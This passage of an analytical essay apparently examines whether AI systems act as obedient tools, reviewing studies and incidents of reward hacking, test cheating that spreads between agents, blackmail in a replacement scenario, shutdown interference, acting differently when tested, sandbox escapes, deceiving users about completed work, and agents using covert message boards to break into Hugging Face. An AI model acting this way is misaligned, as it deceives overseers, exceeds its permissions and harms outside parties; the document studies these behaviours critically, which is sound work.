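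Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and another co-founder of the institute, defines tool AI by its result, as AI that people can control and that helps them with particular goals. He wants governments to regulate AI companies as they do drug companies, with binding standards that a product has to meet before it goes on sale. The company would have to show that it can control the system. This definition can't fail the way Karnofsky's did, because it excludes any system that escapes control. For the same reason, it gives engineers no guidance about what to build, and the difficulty becomes testing whether a system can be controlled.

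Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI" design is the strictest of the three. One part proposes theories to explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Developers would train the system to be accurate about the world, not to please users or bring about any outcome. This is meant to remove the incentive in Armstrong's table, since a system that isn't rewarded when people accept its answers has no incentive to disguise them. The training objective keeps the system a tool, so the design depends on developers choosing that objective and on the training working as intended.

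Bengio and colleagues also propose using the Scientist AI as a guard. An agent would submit each action to it, and the software would block the action if the estimated probability of harm was too high. This could be useful, and it avoids the delay of a human check, but it assumes that people will use agents. Without an agent, the Scientist AI still faces Gwern's point about experiments. Because it may only explain what it has already seen, people have to carry out any experiment it recommends, and a competitor that lets its machine run the laboratory will learn faster.

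### Does training for results produce drive?

All three proposals assume that developers can decide how much of an agent to build. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagree in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a part of that supplement, argues that engineers grow an AI instead of crafting it, so they can't make it a docile tool just by wishing for one. It adds that an AI tends to become more driven as training makes it more effective.

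Roughly, the argument is that developers reward models for finishing hard tasks, which favours models that notice an obstacle, try something else and keep going. Training strengthens whatever in the model leads to this behaviour. The developers may have wanted only a better programming assistant, but they also rewarded persistence. If the only obstacle left is a rule or a person, the model may try to get around that too.

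One of their examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic. When it couldn't get software to pass its tests, it sometimes wrote code that just returned the answers the tests expected. Some users said it also hid this. Neither the users nor Anthropic had asked for cheating, but training had rewarded models that cheated without being caught. Another example is that models invent answers even when instructed to say "I don't know".

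These examples are better evidence against the obedience claim than they are evidence of drive. A model that invents an answer seems to be imitating the confident texts it learned from, which is nearly the opposite of pursuing a goal. The cheating is more relevant because it is an effective way to reach a target. But the user had set the target, which the model met in the sense that the tests passed, and the model didn't necessarily want anything after the task ended.

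Soares defends the general argument in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. He uses "wanting" to mean a pattern of behaviour in which a system keeps returning to the same outcome whatever gets in its way, and he doesn't claim that the system has feelings. A commenter answered that a person can think up plans for destroying the world without wanting to destroy it, and that other systems probably can too. The response was that this shows only that someone can plan one thing without wanting that thing, not that anyone could do such work without wanting anything, even to win the argument or finish the exercise.

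That response is sound, but it is compatible with Drexler's view. A system might want, in Soares's sense, to finish a translation within two seconds and then stop. The claim that long tasks require persistence is nearly true by definition, but it doesn't follow that the persistence will outlast the task or be directed at an outcome nobody chose. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is likely because developers select for results and can't see what else they are selecting. Drexler thinks tight limits on time and resources would select against it.

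Soares accepts that language models don't seem to have preferences that stay consistent over time, unless someone sets them up to behave as though they did. He says this fits what he has always believed. Drexler would expect it too, so the absence of such preferences in a chatbot doesn't show which of them is right. They should disagree about what happens as developers train models on longer and harder tasks. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, models should increasingly work around restrictions they have been told to respect, even when nobody has prompted them to play an agent with its own aims.

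## Experiments on trained models: obedience and goals under test

Yudkowsky, Soares and Drexler disagree about things that researchers can test, at least roughly. An experimenter writes a model's instructions, runs it hundreds of times, then changes one thing, such as a line of the prompt or a batch of training examples. If behaviour that nobody requested appears only after the change, it is fairly clear that the change caused it. Tracing behaviour this way is much easier than working out afterwards what a customer's vague request permitted.

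Most of these experiments test the obedience claim, because a researcher can compare what a model was told to do with what it did. Testing whether a model has goals is harder, because a model that pursues something may only be following the researcher's instructions.

### Narrow lessons with wide effects

In early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues gave GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, extra training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and receives code with a security hole and no warning about it. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Their paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, reports that about 20% of its answers to a set of eight such questions were hostile or dangerous. Some said AI should enslave people. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never answered like this.

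For comparison, a model trained on secure code behaved normally. So did a model trained on the same insecure code in conversations where users said they needed it for a security class. The insecure code alone therefore can't have caused the result. The model in the main experiment seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that gives people insecure code without telling them.

The researchers put the insecure code in the training data, but no example mentioned enslaving anyone. Samuel could still have replied that the model's hostility came from text that people had supplied. But the experiment refutes the obedience claim if that claim means somebody must have had the behaviour in mind.

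Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the training schedule to try to produce a model that learned its narrow task just as well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no convincing case. They also found that training changed the model's internal activity in considerably overlapping ways on the training prompts and on unrelated questions, which suggests that the model uses some of the same internal processes for both. The training did not affect all answers equally, though, and the model's activity beforehand partly predicted which ones would go wrong.

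One objection is that no company trains its product on secretly insecure code, but companies do train models on tasks with imperfect grading. A model may then learn *reward hacking*, earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. (Samuel had blocked a small version of this in his checkers program.) In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing some ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks that the company actually used. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in unrelated tests. In about 12% of attempts, for example, it sabotaged code for research on detecting such cheating. When the researchers told the model in its prompt that cheating was acceptable in this exercise, it cheated as much as before, but most of the unrelated misbehaviour disappeared.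 Presenting the insecure code as material for a security class had made the same difference to GPT-4o.

Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reproduced part of this effect outside Anthropic in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They released their code and some of the trained models for others to check.

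### A test that honest code can't pass

Those studies retrained the model, but *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used released models as they were and gave them an explicit rule. Each agent received a programming problem and some tests to check its code against. One test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions prohibited getting round the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't do the task as specified. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by making the faulty test pass.

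Vaid ran 17 experiments on this plan, with 20,111 agents in total, and fixed each experiment's design, sample size and predictions in advance. An "agent" here is one session of a model, though in some experiments the same agent is counted once per round. About 80% of the sessions used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and the rest used five other commercial models.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid also put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, and 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. The difference came from one sentence in the team instructions explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team members who weren't given it.

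The extra sentence can be read as information about what these agents could get away with, although someone could argue that they were obeying it. Similarly, a company may forbid its staff to forge receipts and also tell them that the accounts office pays any claim with a receipt attached. Staff who then forge receipts are doing what they have learned they can get away with, not following an instruction.

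### Cheating that spreads

Cheating became far more common once an agent could see that a teammate had cheated successfully. These are some of the comparisons, from several of Vaid's experiments:

| Situation | Share that cheated | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted | 94% | 4% when it showed only honest work |
| The record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% | 96% without that line |
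| An honest agent posted a warning after the acceptance | 82% | 20% when the same warning came with an unlabelled cheat |
| The agent moved to a new problem in the same conversation, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% | 32% after seeing an empty record |
| A fresh agent took over the new problem with only the first agent's notes | 39% | 32% after seeing an empty record |

Rejecting cheats deterred later agents less than one might expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

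Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours without labels. Over three further rounds, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30%. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. Warnings from honest agents held the overall share at 12%.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar outcome in a Google DeepMind project without a planted cheater. One agent in a group working on mathematical proofs found a way to get worthless proofs accepted. The platform stored accepted proofs in a shared library, where other agents found them, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

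It is hard to know how much of that was contagion. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out, about another case, that agents that find each other's cheats may already have been looking for ways to cheat. Vaid avoided this problem by planting the records and deciding which agents would see a cheat.

When one accepted cheat was visible, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid warns that another set-up might rank the models differently, since a separate study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. It makes little sense to ask whether machines in general obey their instructions, because models differ and the same model can follow a rule when it works alone but break it nearly every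 time when it works alongside others.

These results are strong evidence against the obedience claim, at least for programming tasks, the only kind Vaid tested. They are weaker evidence about goals, because a label in a file shouldn't have mattered so much if the agents had wanted to cheat all along. Vaid suggests that the agents read the label as permission, or that the record showed them a method that worked. An attempt to find the "permission" inside a small open model was inconclusive. The internal signal was stronger when the cheat was labeled "accepted", but the margins of error overlapped.

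### When an assigned goal meets an order

Several experiments in 2025 tested goals more directly by giving a model an aim and then putting an obstacle in its way. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Aengus Lynch and colleagues had 16 models handle the email of an invented company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model with one that had a different goal. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive over the affair in 96% of runs. The models almost never did anything like this when there was neither a conflict of goals nor a planned replacement, but some did when only one of the two was present.

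Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When it was also instructed to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

Those 7 runs count against the obedience claim. It is less clear what either experiment shows about goals. In both, people had given the model a task it could not finish if it was replaced or switched off. The models behaved as though they valued their own survival, but they may only have been trying to finish the task.

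### Lessons from the apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers who had raised their apes almost as children collected such moments without working out how many would have occurred by chance. Herbert Terrace then recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting the signs. In his longest sentence, of 16 signs, Nim repeatedly demanded an orange.

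The twelve researchers, all at AISI, thought the evidence wasn't good enough for so serious a question, though they didn't think the risks from AI were imaginary. In one famous story, GPT-4 decides to hire a worker online and lies to him about being blind, but a researcher had suggested the website and done the browsing. In another study, models played against a strong chess program, and researchers counted the models' unexpected moves as possible attempts to cheat, though the moves may just have been bad. In a third, models gave wrong answers after researchers had told them to, so the answers were little evidence of disobedience.

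They also argued that a frightening story can make an ordinary result look sinister. If someone tells a model to recommend one dessert and then mentions that another is better, its recommendation may vary. Nobody would call that a threat to humanity, but it has the same structure as a test in which a model sometimes finishes its maths problems and sometimes shuts down. They pointed out that, according to the blackmail study's own supplementary material, the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure.

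Their best comparison is with a good actor, who can improvise as a gangster without revealing whether he would hurt anyone at home. A language model can also play many characters, so its behaviour in one story may be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

### How much the objections explain

Critics who call the scenarios contrived are right about the numbers, since a 96% blackmail rate in a story that leaves the model few other options is not an estimate of how often a model will blackmail anyone in an office. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish a *capability*, what a system can do, from a *propensity*, what it tends to do, and the blackmail study is much better evidence of capability than of propensity. But people who argue that AI has no goals conclude that a machine *cannot* turn against anyone, and showing that one can is enough to refute that conclusion.

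Ambiguous instructions explain much of the shutdown result. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) with a prompt stating that the shutdown took priority over the maths problems, and the models stopped interfering. Palisade later tested more models and found that clearer wording usually reduced the resistance but didn't always remove it.

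Vaid's experiments are harder to explain this way, because the rule against cheating was clear and every agent received it. The sentence about acceptance did make the situation less clear, but when Vaid removed it and left the accepted cheat in the record, 68 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 81 of 84 before. The design also meets most of the other objections. It has comparison groups and fixed predictions, and its scenario is a programming exercise with a mistake in it, which is about as mundane as the one about desserts and gives the model no villain to play.

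Role-play remains a good explanation of the blackmail, and perhaps of emergent misalignment too, since a model that has learned to hand out insecure code may be playing the sort of character who would do that. This is a reason to doubt that the model has lasting desires, and to ask which situations bring out which characters, but it doesn't make the behaviour harmless. Unlike an actor with a prop gun, a model playing a ruthless employee may be connected to a real email account, and its messages will arrive even if it is only playing a part.

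### Models that suspect a test

A model might also behave differently because it suspects that the situation isn't real. In the blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it called the situation a test. The researchers didn't control which it wrote, so this is only a correlation, but it suggests that a model may behave better when it thinks someone is checking. People often dismiss alarming results for the opposite reason, arguing that the model misbehaved because it knew nobody would get hurt.

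That makes good results harder to trust. In November 2026, Anthropic reported tests of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to isolate a program. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, the model used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. The test mainly measures obedience, in the sense of staying within set limits. It doesn't show why a model went outside them, though the most likely reason is that something there was useful for its task.

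Yudkowsky and Soares expect that training for results makes models push harder against restrictions. If they are right, this more capable model should have done worse than Mythos 5, but it did much better. Perhaps Anthropic trained it better, or perhaps it recognised that it was being tested.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses figures that bear on this. Anthropic had examined its models' internal activity during a separate set of behavioural tests, and counted the cases in which a model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. The share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic didn't estimate how much this changed the models' behaviour, or in which direction. The figures do contain one hint. Opus 5.5 was less suspicious than Mythos 5.2 and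 did almost as well in the sandbox, so suspicion probably isn't the whole explanation. But the two sets of tests were different, and a model might find a sandbox with obvious holes especially suspicious. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI had already disagreed in October about whether training or awareness of testing explained why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5.

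AISI has also tested the excuse that a model thought nobody real was involved. Mythos 5 attacked real people during one of its security tests in July 2026. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built simulated copies of the test and ran the model in them. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

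The model therefore seems to have concluded that the situation was fake at least partly because that conclusion was convenient. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to "motivated reasoning" of this kind and to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is consistent with their colleagues' paper about apes, which mainly warned against guessing at a model's beliefs and desires. What a model writes about its situation, including whether the people in it are real, is poor evidence of what it will do.

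### Measuring the pursuit of a goal

Some researchers have tried to define goal-directedness precisely enough to measure it, without assuming anything about an inner life. Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed one such definition in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). The idea is that a system is goal-directed to the extent that supposing it has a goal helps to predict what it does. In simplified form, for a single choice:

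score = log₂(probability of the choice if the system has the goal ÷ probability of the choice at random)

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction with four exits. If it were heading for the depot, it would take the north exit 80% of the time, compared with 25% if it chose at random. If it goes north, the score is log₂(0.80 ÷ 0.25), or about 1.7. A tester would average this score over many junctions and look for the goal that best predicts the robot's choices. If no goal predicts them better than chance, the score is zero. By this measure a thermostat has a goal, which is a drawback for detecting minds but not for predicting what a machine will do next.

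In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how fully a model uses its abilities for a goal that someone has given it. They tested each model on the separate skills that a task required, such as gathering information and carrying out a plan. From the results they estimated how well a model with those skills should do on the whole task, and they compared this with how well it did. Suppose guessing would earn 2 points and a model with these skills should earn 10. If the model actually earns 8, it has used (8 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2), or 75%, of its ability. Most models fell short of 100%, and urging them to try harder made only a moderate difference.

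This is some evidence against the idea that capable models are automatically driven, though developers have since trained models for much longer tasks. A model could also score 100% on this test while having no aim except the one in its instructions.

Nobody has yet clearly shown a model pursuing a lasting goal that was neither given to it nor implied by anyone's instructions. For the system card it published in September 2026, Anthropic monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1 and found certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. It judged that these actions were aimed at completing the user's task, not at any independent goal. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion fits the experiments, in which most of the misbehaviour looks like excessive zeal for an assigned task or like imitation.

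### Goal-like behaviour and will

Samuel thought machines were safe because they had no will, and these experiments don't show that they have one. Soares calls goal-like behaviour "wanting", which requires no feelings. Having a will means caring about the outcome, or at least having wants of one's own that don't disappear when one is given a different script. Researchers can measure goal-like behaviour but have no accepted test for a will. A model's own statements don't provide one, because it learned to write from people who have wants and constantly describe them.

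An aim taken from a user is enough to set a machine against a person who stands in the way, so an argument about risk can rest on behaviour alone. But some risks require more goal-like behaviour than others. To do harm during a task, a system has to pursue an outcome only until the task ends, and the experiments show that some models will do that against explicit instructions. To take power from people gradually, a system would need an aim that stayed much the same across many tasks and conversations, and that it could put aside while people were watching. There is much less evidence that models have such an aim. In Vaid's experiments, the effect of seeing an accepted cheat had largely disappeared once a fresh agent took over, and when the 256-agent networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

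Those agents had lost little except their context, because nothing they did could change their weights. Training changes the weights, and its effects last longer. The model that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code gave hostile answers in new conversations that had nothing to do with code. Nobody had chosen this lasting disposition, but it was a tendency to behave badly in many ways rather than the steady pursuit of one goal. Vaid leaves open what would happen if accepted cheats got into the next model's training data.

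## What deployed systems show about human control

Laboratory tests can't show how much freedom companies and customers give their models or how closely anyone watches the results. The claims about design and oversight depend on both.

### What companies built and people bought

In 2012, Karnofsky's default picture of advanced AI was a tool. By late 2026, several companies were competing to sell agents to the public. OpenAI's Dots are assistants inside ChatGPT that can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched them in September for customers paying $100 a month and extended them on 2 December to those paying $20. Their rivals include Meta's Muse and an agent from the start-up Instinct.

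OpenAI's Dots can work as a tool on one task and as an agent on another. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes them as assistants that take on "ongoing responsibilities", and they don't always wait for a request. In one example, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request "once you approve". Because the user must approve that last step, the Dot is working there as a tool in Karnofsky's sense. But according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), the technology journalist Casey Newton had a Dot that drafted an email to a lawyer and turned down a radio show because it clashed with his calendar.

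Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). This figure shows how many people were willing to try a free product, but not how many came back, connected a bank account or let Muse buy anything without asking. Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, so it will earn money only when a purchase goes through. This gives Meta a reason to remove the human step, in addition to the reasons Gwern argued that customers have.

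This evidence counts against the design claim's assumption about demand, because people evidently want AI that acts. It doesn't show how much of the benefit they would lose by using a tool instead. Finding out would require comparing the same model with and without permission to act.

### Longer tasks and more code

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, has the best-known figures on how much work agents can handle. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's *time horizon*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable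 answers.

A model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds at half the tasks that take a person 27 hours. The model may finish much sooner, so 27 hours is not how long it works unattended. The horizon also doesn't measure how much freedom people give the model in practice, since the test has no user to interrupt the model and nothing real for it to break.

Other researchers have questioned time horizons as a unit of measurement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions, but that a plausible systematic error in the human task times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction,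 putting a 27-hour horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

The results also depend on the kind of work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google have observed in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

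Even with these reservations, the trend is evidence that acting makes AI more capable. To do a day's programming, a model has to run the code, read the errors and try again, rather than print one answer. But it can do all that on a sealed computer, so the trend doesn't show that people must let models act on the outside world.

Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). The percentage doesn't measure who decided what the code should do or how useful it was. Engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line.

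The same filing makes it hard to believe that the engineers review all of the code closely. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If checking a day's code took 10 minutes in 2024, it would now take over seven and a half hours at the same reading speed. The engineers must be reading faster, skipping some of the code, or leaving part of the checking to software, and the filing's figures don't show which.

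### How often people check

The most detailed data on what users do come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. Part of it is about Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users can instead turn on automatic approval for all actions. Those with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

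Comparing use of the same model with and without human approval of each step is close to the missing comparison between a tool and an agent, because only the approval changes. Many people stopped approving steps once they knew the product, which supports Gwern's argument that there is pressure to drop human approval. But many experienced users kept at least some approvals, so the pressure could be resisted.

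Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic suggests that these users had replaced approval with active monitoring, and argues that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters. That standard is reasonable, but the interruptions don't show that users meet it. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user who stops Claude for being slow is watching it, but might still miss a harmful command.

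Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on Claude. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, the reverse of what anyone relying on people to catch an agent's mistakes on difficult tasks would want.

These figures are rough. Claude did the classifying, Anthropic couldn't see whether customers reviewed the work later, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering. The study also predates Dots, whose users are less likely than programmers to recognize a dangerous step.

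Counting approvals doesn't show whether people read what they approve. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites a 93% approval rate for agents' requests, but a perfectly careful user would approve the same share if 93% of the requests were harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly have to click "approve" stop looking closely. Auto mode replaces most of these requests with automatic checks. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that this is better than constant clicking, but points out that it would have failed to prevent the harmful action in 11% of cases.

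To tell whether people check a system's advice or approve it out of habit, researchers need to include advice they know is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 breast scans, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the right answer about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. The study shows that people with the right training, the evidence in front of them and the final say can still follow bad advice. It doesn't measure how often doctors make mistakes in a clinic, because the researchers chose the wrong suggestions deliberately.

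### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No customer was using the agents, and OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The case is therefore much better evidence of how well an AI company supervises its own systems than of how well people supervise Dots.

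The agents were taking a security test called ExploitGym. Each received a program with a particular flaw and had to use that flaw to obtain a secret string, the "flag". Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research, examined the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the instructions clearly permitted only the intended flaw. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other. Many also had a task that was probably impossible, since 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's trials.

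The trouble had begun two months earlier. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes a training exercise on 8 May in which an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files it couldn't reach. The agent tried and failed to get internet access through an internal server that supplied software. On 12 May, another agent left a note on that server asking for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the server became a message board. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.

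On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the server. Monitoring software raised an alarm the next day. Staff connected the activity to the test, worked out that the agents were using the server as a message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI then took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed testing on 7 July.

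The agents had a new message board by the next day. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used it over the following days, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 July, one agent found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used such details and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run commands there, read private data and download four private collections of code. Although most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed (Fortune, 2026), they went from a foothold in one part of the system to control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

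Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, shut the agents out and reported it to law enforcement. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack from start to finish, but did not say whose system it was. The company had detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

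Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about agents inside its own infrastructure. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible, and by 25 July it had stopped all use of the research model that did most of the damage.

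### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI's report says the agents attacked another company to look for solutions to steal. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to know how the test was scored. The agents had already found a way to work out the flags without using the intended flaw, but they had read a research paper about ExploitGym and expected a scorer to check their records and disqualify anyone who had cheated. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags, without the attack.

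The outside investigation was limited to six working days and did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The agents had produced far too much text for three people to read, so the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

The case is strong evidence against the obedience claim because the agents broke a clear instruction and often acknowledged in their written reasoning that their actions were out of bounds. A defender could correctly reply that OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent. But OpenAI also found that training had sometimes unintentionally rewarded agents for cheating and for probing the systems around them, and that both habits had become more common as training went on. This finding partly answers the question Vaid left open about training on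 accepted cheats. It also fits Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that training for results produces models that push against restrictions.

The evidence on goals is more mixed. People had set the task, and the attack was a means to passing it, which Samuel would have called a subsidiary intention. But some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the other agents. Nobody had given them that aim, though OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in other settings, and the agents may have carried the habit over. Either way, there is no sign of an aim that would have outlasted the test. The claim that machines have no goals of their own still holds in that narrow sense. Its conclusion that such machines can't turn against anyone does not, because the agents broke into Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with the test.

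The events of 27 June are the strongest evidence against the oversight claim. OpenAI's staff had an alarm, the correct explanation and the power to stop the test, but they let it run. They could have switched the agents off at any time but didn't see that they needed to, which was Wiener's worry about off switches. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

OpenAI also argues that its product safeguards would have caught the attack. When it tested them afterwards, a second model that reviews risky steps flagged most of the dangerous ones, and the instructions used in its products made attacks on outside systems over 100 times rarer. These early results come from the company itself, but they are encouraging and suggest that people can keep agents under control if they use the protections they have. However, the reviewer is another model, and a person sees only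 what it passes on.

The break-in partly supports the design claim, because OpenAI had built agents and tried to confine them rather than building tool AI. A program that could only display a suggested attack would not have harmed Hugging Face unless a person had carried it out. The responsibility claim also stands, since the dispute was never about whether to blame the agents instead of OpenAI. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

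Since that episode, both Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed numerous cases of agents hacking outside networks while pursuing goals they had been given, as the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) notes in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*. These cases make the episode harder to treat as a freak accident. Newsroom America reported that OpenAI abandoned a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. Such deception matters for ordinary customers, who often have only the agent's own account of its work to go on.

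### When a human decides on a target

The strongest safeguard in war is supposed to be that a human decides. The United States uses Maven, a system from the data company Palantir, to combine intelligence and help officers select targets. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

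A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 strikes in a day is one about every 86 seconds. It is tempting to conclude that somebody had 86 seconds to consider each target, but the figure is a rate of output, not the length of a review. If several teams work at once, each has longer:

average time per target = number of teams × 86,400 seconds ÷ number of targets

One team working around the clock for a day would have 86 seconds for each of 1,000 targets, while 50 teams dividing the list would have 72 minutes for each. Officers may also have reviewed many of the targets weeks before the war. But if one commander had to give final approval to every strike that day, they would have had at most 86 seconds for each, however long the staff had spent. To judge the quality of the reviews, an outsider would need to know how many people examined each target, how long they took, what they could see, and how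 often they rejected one.

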